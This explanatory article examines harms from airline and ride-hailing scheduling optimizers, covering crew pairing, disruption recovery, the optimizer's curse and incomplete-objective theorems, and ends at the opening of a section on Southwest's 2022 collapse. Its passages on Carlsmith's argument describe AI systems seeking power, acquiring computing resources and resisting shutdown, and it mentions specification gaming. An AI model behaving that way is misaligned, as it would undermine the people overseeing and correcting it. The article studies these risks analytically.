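# Harms from scheduling and logistics optimizers that never sought power

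## What a scheduling optimizer is, and whether it counts as an agentic planner

A scheduling optimizer is a program that searches possible rosters, routes or task assignments for the one that scores best on a set objective within set limits. Airlines use these programs to assign crews and aircraft to flights, ride-hailing companies to match drivers with passengers, and shops and warehouses to fill shifts and assign tasks. The methods come from operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that airlines have used for more than half a century. The programs save money and mostly go unnoticed, but they have also appeared in accounts of serious trouble, from the collapse of Southwest Airlines' operations in December 2022 to injuries in warehouses. Nobody has reported that the software tried to gain power in any of these cases.

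That sets optimizers apart from the systems that much writing on AI risk focuses on. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, locates the worst danger in systems that plan, understand the world well enough to see how power would help their plans, and therefore seek it. An optimizer also plans, in some sense. Whether it plans in Carlsmith's sense depends on what the program computes, and the answer affects what the optimizer's record can be evidence for.

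### Crew pairing

An airline sets its timetable before it assigns crews to the flights. A flight leg is one take-off and one landing. A pairing is a legal sequence of legs for one crew, starting and ending at the crew's home base. *Tactical fleet assignment and crew pairing problem with crew flight time allocation* (2022) gives the usual length as one to five days. The crew pairing problem is to choose pairings that cover every leg exactly once at the least total cost.

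The objective is the quantity that the program minimizes or maximizes. *Aircraft routing and crew pairing* (Parmentier and Meunier, 2017) gives Air France's objective as the sum of crew wages and hotel nights. The variables are what the program may set: one for each possible pairing, equal to 1 if the plan uses it and 0 otherwise. The constraints are the limits that a plan must respect. One requires every leg to belong to exactly one chosen pairing. Others come from regulators and union contracts, and Air France's collective agreements run to hundreds of pages. *Variational Quantum Optimization Benchmark Suite for Airline Crew Pairing and More* (2025), a set of test problems, has simpler default limits: at most four flights and twelve hours in a duty (one day's work), at least nine and a half hours of rest between duties, and at most four days in a pairing.

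One formulation, in *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (2020), lets more than one crew board the same flight and adds a penalty to the objective whenever a crew rides as passengers to reach its next job. The airline chooses the size of the penalty.

Four flights are enough to show what the search does. Flights 1 and 4 go out from the base to the same city and flights 2 and 3 come back, so every legal pairing joins one outbound flight to one return. Pairing {1,2} costs 5 and {3,4} costs 5. Pairing {1,3} costs only 4, and {2,4}, which keeps a crew waiting longest, costs 7. With y₁₂ as the variable for pairing {1,2}, and so on, the problem reads:

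minimize 5y₁₂ + 5y₃₄ + 4y₁₃ + 7y₂₄

subject to

- y₁₂ + y₁₃ = 1 (flight 1)
- y₁₂ + y₂₄ = 1 (flight 2)
- y₃₄ + y₁₃ = 1 (flight 3)
- y₃₄ + y₂₄ = 1 (flight 4)

Only two plans satisfy all four equations. {1,2} with {3,4} costs 10, and {1,3} with {2,4} costs 11. The best plan leaves out the cheapest pairing, {1,3}, because using it would require pairing flights 2 and 4 at a cost of 7. A change in one cost can also change every crew's work. If the cost of {1,2} rises from 5 to 7, the first plan costs 12, so the second becomes the best and both crews get different work.

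A large airline has several thousand flights and too many legal pairings to list, so solvers build the list as they go, using a method called column generation. Parmentier and Meunier's version starts with a small set of pairings that covers every flight. It solves a relaxed problem, in which a plan may use a fraction of a pairing, and uses the solution to derive a price for covering each flight. Then it looks for a pairing that costs less than the sum of its flights' prices, adds it to the list and solves again.

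Suppose the list in the small case starts with only {1,3} and {2,4}. Splitting their costs evenly gives a price of 2 for flights 1 and 3, and 3.5 for flights 2 and 4. At those prices, flights 1 and 2 are worth 5.5 together, but the pairing {1,2} costs only 5, so it joins the list. In the next round {3,4} joins too, which makes the plan that costs 10 available. When no underpriced pairing remains, the cost of the relaxed solution is a floor, since no real plan can cost less. The algorithm then finds the cheapest whole-number plan it can make from the list, and the cost of that plan is a ceiling. It uses the gap between floor and ceiling to find every other pairing that could be part of a cheaper plan, adds those pairings to the list, and solves one last time. The result is provably the cheapest plan. For Air France's instances this took a few minutes.

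Some newer solvers use machine learning to steer the search. *Beyond Decoupled Decisions* (2026) tested one such method on pieces of monthly airline schedules of 1,013 to 7,766 legs. The method cut solving time by 35% on small pieces and 45% on large ones, and its learned part does not change the objective.

The "cheapest" plan is cheapest only by the costs in the formula. Slack is spare time, staff or equipment in a plan that can absorb disruptions but goes unused on a normal day. If the formula counts only wages and hotel nights, slack can appear only as an expense. Parmentier and Meunier note that their Air France model for a related task, assigning aircraft to flights, does not account for delay.

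### Planning, recovery and dispatch

Airlines run the crew-pairing solver well before the flights. Planning staff can inspect the result and rerun the solver with different limits before crews fly the pairings.

When an aircraft stays in maintenance or bad weather closes an airport, staff in the airline's operations control centre must find a workable new schedule, a task called recovery. At KLM, de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025) built a solver for it, described in *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search*. The solver can swap flights between aircraft or between pilots, delay flights or cancel them. It minimizes the combined cost of operating, delaying and cancelling flights and of breaking passengers' connections. Staff need the answer within a few minutes because passengers, ground handlers, the airport and air traffic control all have to hear of the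 changes and adjust. The solver takes under 30 seconds on average. In tests on KLM's data, it cut the costs of delays, cancellations and missed connections by 40% compared with letting delays run on through the schedule. It leaves out standby crews, and de Bruin and colleagues say it is safe to assume that none remain in a heavy disruption.

The Lufthansa Group uses an integrated recovery model, but many airlines use less integrated methods. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) describes control centres that rely on manual adjustments and controllers' experience. They typically repair the aircraft schedule first, then crew schedules, then passenger itineraries. This order can cause problems, because a delay that fixes the aircraft schedule may push the crew past their legal hours.

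In real-time dispatch, the plan is never finished. Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, gathers the open requests and free drivers every few seconds and solves one matching problem for the whole batch. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) uses an example much like the four flights to show why. Rider 1 is two minutes from driver B and three from driver A. Rider 2, who requests a car moments later, is five minutes from B and ten from A. If a program sent the nearest free driver to each rider in turn, the drivers would spend a total of 12 minutes reaching the riders. Sending A to rider 1 and B to rider 2 takes 8 minutes.

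Lyft's current matching algorithm also looks further ahead. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its estimates from the results of its own actions, to estimate what a driver can expect to earn after the trip ends, and it includes this estimate in the score of each match. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system at DiDi, a Chinese company, that repeats the assignment every two seconds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of matches on ride-hailing platforms at tens of millions a day, and notes that at DiDi reinforcement learning only estimates the long-run values, while a standard matching algorithm makes the assignments.

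So people review the optimizer's output before it takes effect in planning and recovery, but mostly not in dispatch, where matches arrive every two seconds, too fast for any employee to check. The driver can still refuse a match, and DiDi's formula weights each one by the probability that driver and passenger will go through with it.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) draw roughly the same boundary, treating a recommendation that takes effect automatically as a decision. They are less clear on whether an optimizer counts as AI. They list search and optimisation methods among AI techniques, but exclude classical heuristics and machine-learning models that only speed up established optimisation. The second exclusion fairly describes the method in *Beyond Decoupled Decisions*. The guidelines are not binding and call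 for case-by-case judgment. The legal label is therefore a poor guide to which of these programs to worry about.

### Carlsmith's terms

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. No scheduling optimizer comes close to this. The other two properties need closer examination.

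By Carlsmith's definition, a system engages in agentic planning if it has objectives, uses models of the world to make plans that serve them, and executes those plans. He has in mind something close to what people do when they plan a trip and then take it, using their understanding of how actions lead to outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes score well. The definition is broad enough to include systems that don't learn once they are in use, have only short-term aims, or plan only when somebody gives them a task. It may even include a program that can only answer questions. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game or video game and uses it to plan moves, qualifies, and so do various self-driving cars, as Carlsmith understands them. Thermostats and forest fires do not qualify, and neither does a system that merely generates plans. A language model that continues the words "an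 excellent business plan" has written a plan, but it need not have chosen those words because they promote its objectives.

A system has strategic awareness if it plans using models good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too.

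Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help achieve an objective. Carlsmith is concerned with power-seeking that designers did not intend and that results from faulty objectives. He expects it by default from capable systems that plan with strategic awareness to achieve faulty objectives, because power is useful for almost any goal.

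Carlsmith's contrasting example is close to a logistics optimizer. A program that runs an electrical grid is meant to supply both town A and town B, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. The harm may be severe. Carlsmith still considers the program much less dangerous because it does not try to break into other computers to improve its calculations and does not resist when engineers take it off the grid.

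### Does a crew solver plan?

There is a good case that a scheduling optimizer counts as an agentic planner. A crew solver has an objective and chooses the plan that scores best against it, whereas the business-plan writer may have no such objective. The solver also has a kind of model, which covers which legs connect, which sequences are legal and what each one costs. Carlsmith's examples of algorithms that do this kind of planning explicitly include programs that search over possible sequences of actions and evaluate them, and column generation fits that description. If MuZero counts because it plans moves in board games, it seems arbitrary to exclude a program that plans an airline's pilot schedules for the next month.

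However, the definition includes the word "executes", and a crew solver only writes its plan to a file. Its model is also thinner than MuZero's, which predicts what follows from a move. The solver takes the cost of each pairing from a formula that somebody supplied, and it has no representation of what happens once the plan goes out, such as a late crew delaying the next flight. A program that works out how to fit the most boxes into a lorry also searches for a best arrangement, but hardly anyone would compare it to a person planning a journey.

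The objection about execution is the weaker one. Carlsmith says that several components can plan agentically together even if none does so alone, and that people can perform some of the sub-tasks. He adds in a note that a human step may make no difference if it does not meaningfully constrain what the whole system does. If a planning department passes on the solver's schedule unread and crews have to fly it, the solver, the department and the crews together make and execute plans.

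The thinness of the model is harder to dismiss, at least for crew pairing. Lyft's and DiDi's dispatchers do better on both counts, because they send out offers themselves and their learned values estimate how a match made now will affect a driver's later earnings. They seem to meet Carlsmith's definition about as well as a self-driving car does. The crew solver is a borderline case that the definition is too loose to settle.

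Whether or not these programs plan agentically, they lack the strategic awareness that power-seeking of Carlsmith's kind requires. The variables in a crew solver stand for pairings. No combination of them amounts to renting a server, misleading a manager or staying switched on, so the search cannot find such a plan however long it runs. DiDi's learned model is a table with one value for each location and no entry for the company shutting the program down.

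### Agency by degrees

Other researchers avoid the yes-or-no question. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
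- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or its predictions reach far ahead.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopted the same four. Chan and colleagues don't score them, so the placements in this table are a matter of judgment.

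| | Crew pairing in advance | Recovery after disruption | Real-time dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High within dense working rules | High within a fixed set of moves | High; learning also sets part of the score |
| Directness of impact | Low; planners can review the output | Low to medium; controllers have minutes to review | High; offers go straight to drivers |
| Goal-directedness | Very high | Very high | Very high |
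| Long-term planning | Days within each pairing | Until the original schedule resumes | Seconds per batch, plus estimates of later earnings |

All three kinds of program minimize or maximize an explicit formula, so they hardly differ in goal-directedness. They differ most in directness of impact. A company can increase that without changing the algorithm, either by removing the person who checks the output or by giving that person too little time to check it.

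A system can have a substantial impact even when it acts only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, have a separate category, the mediated environment, for systems that affect the world only through people who interpret or carry out their output. They rank a system with intermediate impact in a mediated environment equally with one that has constrained impact but acts directly on physical things. A crew solver whose plan sends a whole workforce around a continent probably belongs in that intermediate range.

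Neither scheme shifts blame from people to programs. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not make the people behind it less responsible. This matters especially for optimizers, because an employer may well use one to gain more control over its workers. In that case the employer is seeking power and using the program to get it.

### Three meanings of "the criterion"

A danger criterion is a rule for judging from an AI system's properties whether it is dangerous enough for special concern. "Agentic planning is the criterion" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others.

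It can mean that agentic planning is necessary for existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith comes close to this position but does not quite hold it, since he calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour but grants that there are other ways to worry. Harms such as stranded passengers and injured warehouse workers cannot refute even a strict version of this claim, because nobody thinks they are existential and Carlsmith argues that people can contain harm from systems that do not seek power.

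It can also mean that agentic planning is necessary for serious harm of any kind. A single case of serious harm would refute this claim, given proof that software that does not plan agentically caused a real share of the damage. Carlsmith does not make this claim, and says outright that systems which never seek power "may cause a lot of harm". But a regulator that examined only agentic planners would be acting as if the claim were true.

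Whether the crew solver counts as an agentic planner is debatable, so anyone who claims that serious harm requires agentic planning can reply that the solver was a planner. That reply doesn't support the related claim that serious harm requires strategic awareness or power-seeking, because optimizers have neither on any reading. Harms without power-seeking are therefore a clearer test of the second claim than of the first.

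The claim can also mean that agentic planning is sufficient for danger. A harmless planner, such as MuZero playing Atari games, would refute that version, but harmful systems that do not plan have no bearing on it. Carlsmith's own argument requires advanced capability, strategic awareness and objectives that have gone wrong, in addition to planning.

If serious harm does not require power-seeking, a broader criterion must rest on some other property, and the record of optimizers suggests three: brittleness, harmful proxies and specification gaming. A brittle plan or planner works well in expected conditions and fails badly outside them. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as items picked per hour for good work, and it becomes harmful when a program improves the measure at the expense of the thing itself. AI researchers also study a related problem, specification gaming,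 in which behaviour satisfies the letter of an objective without the intended result. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming but, at that date, no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system.

A system is opaque when the people it affects, and sometimes its operators, cannot learn how it reached a decision or contest it. Opacity matters most in algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Even the four-flight plan is slightly opaque, because the crew on {1,2} could learn why they did not get the shorter day of {1,3} only by seeing the cost of {2,4}, a pairing that nobody flew.

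## What theory predicts about optimized plans and incomplete objectives

Several mathematical results predict that optimization will do harm under certain conditions, even if the program does not understand the world or seek power. They assume only an objective, some constraints and an effective search, so they apply to a crew-scheduling solver whether or not it counts as an agentic planner. The simplest case concerns slack and can be shown with arithmetic.

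### Slack and storms

An invented airline has ten crews, and each makes three connections a day, with 30 minutes between landing and the next departure. Each connection has a 0.1 probability of being missed, meaning that the crew lands too late to take the next flight out on time. A crew makes all three connections with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so it misses at least one with probability 0.271. On an average day, 2.7 of the ten crews miss at least one connection.

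Now stretch the gaps to 60 minutes, which cuts the chance of a miss to 0.02. Crews that wait longer fly less, so the airline has to employ an eleventh. Each crew now misses a connection with probability 1 − 0.98³, about 0.059, and the average falls to 0.65 crews a day. (This still counts three connections for every crew, slightly more than the same timetable would need.)

The longer gaps prevent about two crews a day from being stranded, and they add the wages of one extra crew. They save the airline money if a stranded crew costs it more than about half of a crew's daily wages. In that case, an optimizer whose objective includes the cost of stranded crews would choose the eleven-crew plan. If the objective includes only wages, the optimizer will choose ten crews however much the missed connections cost.

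All this treats the connections as independent, in which case all ten crews miss a connection on the same day about twice in a million days, or once in roughly 1,300 years. But suppose that one day in fifty brings a storm that makes every arrival 45 minutes late, and that on other days connections fail slightly less often, so that each 30-minute connection still fails with probability 0.1 overall. All ten crews now miss a connection on the same day about once every fifty days, yet an analyst who checked the failure rate of each connection would notice no difference. The average number of stranded crews even falls, from 2.7 to 2.4, because the missed connections are concentrated on storm days.

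Losing ten crews at once costs more than ten times as much as losing one, because standby crews can cover for only one or two. When all ten are out of place, the airline has nobody to send, and the next day begins with crews and aircraft in the wrong cities. Suppose such a day costs as much as a hundred separate strandings. The tight plan then costs the equivalent of 4.2 separate strandings a day on average, while a planner who assumed crews are stranded independently would expect 2.7. The 60-minute gaps hold through a 45-minute delay, so the same planner would estimate their benefit at 2.1 strandings a day when it is about 3.6. A storm that delayed every arrival by 90 minutes would strand crews under both plans.

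### The price of protection

A cost-minimizing search tends to find tight plans. In a linear program, where the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the variables, a best plan lies at a corner of the region of permitted plans, where some constraints hold with nothing to spare. If the numbers in such a constraint are uncertain, and errors are equally likely in either direction, the plan will break the constraint about half the time.

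Robust optimization is the search for plans that stay workable when the data are wrong. One of its standard methods comes from Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Take a constraint with n uncertain numbers,

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

in which no x is negative and each aⱼ may turn out to be as much as dⱼ above its estimate. The planner picks a number Γ between 0 and n, called the budget of uncertainty. The plan must then leave room for the Γ most damaging increases at once:

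a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (largest sum of any Γ of the terms dⱼxⱼ) ≤ b.

Suppose the law limits a duty to twelve hours and each of its four flights may overrun by half an hour. If Γ is the number of flights whose overruns the plan must absorb, the planner can schedule up to twelve hours with Γ = 0, eleven with Γ = 2, and ten with Γ = 4, which guards against every flight overrunning. The price of robustness is the amount the stricter limit adds to the cost of the plan.

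Bertsimas and Sim proved that the protected problem is still a linear program, so ordinary solvers can handle it. They also proved that if the errors are independent and symmetric, the plan breaks the constraint with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain numbers and Γ is the number of increases the plan leaves room for. With 100 uncertain numbers and room for 30 increases, the bound is about 1.1%, so most planners would have little reason to protect against all 100.

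The storm also invalidates this calculation, because a plan with room for 30 increases can fail if all 100 journey times lengthen together. A weaker guarantee requires no assumption about probabilities. The plan works as long as no more than Γ of the numbers are wrong, and none by more than its dⱼ. A planner who worries about storms can raise Γ, or treat the storm as a single uncertain quantity that changes all the journey times at once.

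### Protection in the expected places

Protection can also end up in the wrong places. An optimizer with a fixed amount of it will concentrate it where trouble usually strikes, which leaves little for trouble elsewhere. In 1999, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, modelled this with an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands somewhere, more often in some cells than in others. If it hits a tree, it burns every tree connected to that one. The yield is

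Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩,

where ρ is the share of cells with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns.

In a forest planted at random, the yield rises with density up to a critical point. Beyond that point, the trees join into one huge stand, so a single spark can burn most of the forest and the yield drops towards zero. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each in the cell that most increased the expected yield. This produced dense blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, and a yield above 0.9.

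A plan optimized for expected conditions can do worse than a simpler plan when conditions change. In a small example, two strips of forest have 100 trees each, and the owner can afford six firebreaks. Nine sparks in ten land on the eastern strip. The best arrangement puts five breaks in the east and one in the west, and loses an average of 20 trees per spark, compared with 25 for three breaks in each strip. If the weather changes and nine sparks in ten land in the west, the optimized forest loses an average of 47 trees per spark, while the evenly divided one still loses 25.

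Carlson and Doyle found the same brittleness in the grid. When they tuned the forest to sparks that followed a bell curve and then scattered the sparks evenly, large fires became more common than small ones. One stray tree in a firebreak was enough to let the fire through. The tuned forest was still much safer than a random one of the same density when the sparks fell in the pattern it was designed for. To reduce the brittleness, they suggest settling for less than the peak yield, which for an airline means accepting some slack.

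They also warn that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Carlson and Doyle argue that the sizes of failures in optimized systems follow a power law, meaning that very large failures are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a generalized version of the model produces this result only because other power laws are built into it. The objection does not affect the finding of brittleness, since the two-strip forest involves no power law. Carlson and Doyle also call the power law the least important of the features they describe.

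### The optimizer's curse

Even when cost estimates are right on average, the estimates for the plans an optimizer picks can be too low on average. Suppose an airline has two possible rosters that would each cost 10, and each roster's estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The optimizer picks the roster with the lower estimate, which is 9 three times in four and 11 only when both estimates are 11. On average, the airline expects to pay 9.5 but pays 10.

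James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their version concerns values, which should be high, where the roster example has costs. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ an estimate with no bias, so that E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ. If i* is the option with the highest estimate, then

E[Vᵢ* − μᵢ* | μ] ≥ 0.

On average, the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate, and usually less. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so it is overestimated by at least as much. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates.

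An optimizer that minimizes cost tends to underestimate it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the average of the lowest estimate can't exceed the lowest of the average estimates. More data makes the error smaller, but *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that the probability of being too optimistic does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

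The bias can be large. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 of the errors' standard deviation, and with ten options it is 1.54. It falls when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. The bias also falls when the errors are positively correlated. A crew solver compares an enormous number of plans, but most of them share pairings and therefore errors, so the figure for ten unrelated options is a poor guide to the size of the bias in a real roster. The direction of the bias is easier to predict. If the objective includes the expected cost of delay, the search will favour connections that look safer than they are, because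 underestimating their risk lowers their apparent cost.

In Smith and Winkler's remedy, before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for how good such options usually are. Bayes' rule then pulls each estimate towards the prior, with noisier estimates pulled further. Choosing by these adjusted values removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get such a prior, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes the method as sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when someone has already selected the best-looking option.

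Another common remedy is to choose a plan with one half of the data and evaluate it with the other. According to Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, this may not help either when analysts use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under decisions that nobody made. Models fitted to separate halves of the data can make the same systematic mistakes, and an optimizer will pick the decisions that those mistakes make look better than they are. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on such a model.

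Bastani and colleagues tested the problem on programs that assign refugees to cities to raise employment, a task similar to crew assignment. They simulated a population in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still reported gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published studies. The published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research groups established gains with new estimates that need no such model. But an operator who buys an optimizer because of its simulated savings should expect to save less than the simulation predicts.

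### Objectives that leave things out

An objective may also measure only part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and people's utility U(s) rises with each one. Each attribute has a floor bᵢ, and a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, means that beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The program receives a proxy objective that covers only J of the attributes, where J < L. The paper calls the program a robot, but the analysis requires only that it keep raising the proxy towards the highest reachable value, as a crew solver does.

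Their first theorem is that if the process settles at some state s*, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k outside the proxy.

If an attribute left out of the objective were still above its minimum, the program could give up some of it to gain more of an attribute the objective includes, so the process would not have converged.

The damage may take a while to appear. Suppose people value a roster by the sum of its savings and recovery time, and the squares of the two can add up to at most 100. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a similar limit for a program that recommends posts to users.) The roster starts with savings of 2 and recovery time of 9.8, a total of 11.8. A program that maximizes savings alone first raises the total, which peaks at 14.1 when savings and recovery time are each about 7.1. A manager who reviewed the program at that point would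 call it a success. But the program continues until savings reach 10 and recovery time falls to 0, which leaves a total of 10, lower than at the start.

According to the second theorem, optimizing an incomplete proxy can eventually push people's utility below any level u, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is guaranteed for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each u, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. One sufficient condition is a strong form of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses.

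For rosters, the floors matter most. The law sets a minimum for rest between duties, so the first theorem predicts that a solver that minimizes only cost will cut rest to that minimum wherever rest costs money. The second theorem's unlimited losses can't occur for rest while the legal floor holds. Other things workers value, such as a predictable week or freedom from the strain of a warehouse pace target, may have a much lower floor or none. The theorems also depend on competition for resources, so if an extra hour of rest costs nothing, nothing in the objective pushes rest down.

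Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the program hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when people care about many things, some of them unknown. The second is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, always including the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the program wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the program can waste resources, only switching it off at once guarantees against loss.

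An airline that makes a new roster every month has plenty of chances to revise the objective. People may also have time to revise the objective of a dispatcher that matches drivers every two seconds, because the time available depends on how fast the drivers' conditions change, which may take weeks. People must also remain able to revise the objective. A crew solver cannot stop them, but an employer who profits from the old objective may not want to change it.

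*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work with proposals to limit how hard a system optimizes. Stopping a crew-scheduling solver early would be a crude way to do this, because if the resulting plan costs 1% more than the best one, the extra money may go to hotel nights without adding any slack.

### How delays spread

The invented airline counted only the crews that missed a connection and ignored the flights that were late as a result. Baty and Parmentier (2026), in *Managing delay in tail assignment*, give the basic equation for one aircraft in their work for Air France:

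departure delay = new delay + max(previous arrival delay − slack, 0).

Slack here is the scheduled ground time left over after an aircraft's usual turnaround. If an aircraft lands 45 minutes late and has 10 minutes of slack before each later flight, the next four flights leave 35, 25, 15 and 5 minutes late. With 30 minutes of slack, the next flight leaves 15 minutes late and the rest leave on time. With no slack, every later flight leaves 45 minutes late, plus any new delay.

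Tracking a single aircraft misses much of how delay spreads, because delay also passes between aircraft through shared airport resources, crews and transferring passengers. To capture this, *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset of flight delays, adds links between aircraft that use the same airport at about the same time. Models also often leave out slack. *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) criticizes earlier work for not accounting for whether time on the ground absorbs a delay before the next departure.

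In *Network science approach for identifying disruptive elements of an airline*, Chauhan, Ledwoch and colleagues (2023) mapped one airline's timetable and its record of past delays as two networks. They found that a delay could reach any part of the airline's network within four flights, and that passenger connections spread more disruption than any other type. The flights and airports that looked most disruptive in the timetable had also caused the most disruption in practice. Chauhan and colleagues take this as a sign that the timetable was partly at fault, and suggest more slack for the disruptive flights and alternate crews for the disruptive crew connections. They did not compare timetables made with and without an optimizer, so any tight timetable may have the same fault, whether or not an optimizer produced it.

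*A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025) presents a more abstract model of how failures spread between airports. Each airport gathers stress at random until it reaches a threshold and fails, then passes a share β of its stress to connected airports, which may fail in turn. When β is 0.5, no failure spreads beyond 16 airports. At 0.75, the risk of a system-wide failure is 0.1% for a network built around hubs and 0.2% for one with many direct routes between cities. At 0.99, these risks are 37.1% and 61.6%. The stress that airports do not pass on works much like slack, and the results suggest that losing the last of it is far more dangerous than losing the first half.

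Salvaña and colleagues blame the fragility of American air traffic partly on decades of optimization for efficiency, but their model contains no optimizer. Stress builds up at random, and they set the parameter β by hand. The simulations support the claim that networks with little slack are prone to cascades, but they provide no evidence about what removed the slack.

### From a possible mechanism to a cause

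An analyst also cannot tell from the sizes of past disruptions alone whether optimization made them worse, because two different theories can explain the same pattern. Salvaña and colleagues found that the number of American airports disrupted at once follows a power law. They read this as a sign of self-organized criticality, the theory that a system can drift by itself into a state where a small trigger may set off a failure of any size. In Carlson and Doyle's theory, power laws result from deliberate design. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) finds that the two theories differ mainly in how they explain large, possibly catastrophic events.

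Inferring from records how delays spread has a similar weakness. *Functional Connectivity Networks for Transportation Delay Analysis* (2025) reviews methods that look for links between airports' average hourly delays. A storm that crosses two airports in turn could produce such a link even if no late aircraft flew between them. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (2025) reconstructs Southwest's network as it was in December 2022 and claims only "a possible causal mechanism". To show that an optimizer contributed to a particular collapse, an investigator would need the plan it produced and a good estimate of how a looser plan would have fared in the same storm.

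Operations researchers can also reply that none of this is an argument against optimizers, because an optimizer will include slack in a plan if the user specifies it. They have built several that do. The model in *Robust flight schedules with stochastic programming* (2020) adds time buffers to flight connections and can cut delays significantly compared with a plan that ignores uncertainty. *Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* (2022) changes the costs in the crew-pairing problem to include the expected staff shortage on the day of the flights.

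Baty and Parmentier's work at Air France gives the clearest figures. Airlines commonly guard against delays by requiring a fixed buffer between flights, but this often leaves no plan that covers every flight, and staff then have to repair the problem by hand. Baty and Parmentier instead put the cost of delay into the objective. On 129 past planning problems, this raised operating costs by an average of 21% but cut delay costs by 79%, and total cost fell by 62%. They acknowledge that the comparison favors their method, because the baseline plans ignored delay and had none of the buffers that airlines use in practice. The optimizer's curse probably explains little of the gain, because when every plan was scored on 100 scenarios of random delays, plans built from only five scenarios did as well as plans built from a hundred.

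Because each scenario covers the whole schedule, it can include a storm that delays many flights together, which the calculation for the ten crews left out. The plan still doesn't account for kinds of storms that appear in none of the scenarios. The reply is right that nothing in the mathematics forces an optimizer to remove slack, and it places responsibility on whoever sets the objective. But the operator decides how much slack to include based on its own costs. An airline that counts a stranded passenger only as the compensation it owes will schedule less slack than its passengers would want, even if its model of delay is perfect.

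## The inquiries into Southwest Airlines' collapse of December 2022

Between 21 and 29 December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,700 flights, roughly half its schedule, according to WSVN's *Southwest Airlines is testing a software fix*. The disruption began with a winter storm named Elliott, which hit every large American airline, but the others recovered faster. Southwest was still cancelling most of its flights after the worst of the weather had passed, although it had aircraft, pilots and flight attendants available. Its executives and its unions both pointed to the optimizer that reassigns crews after a disruption.

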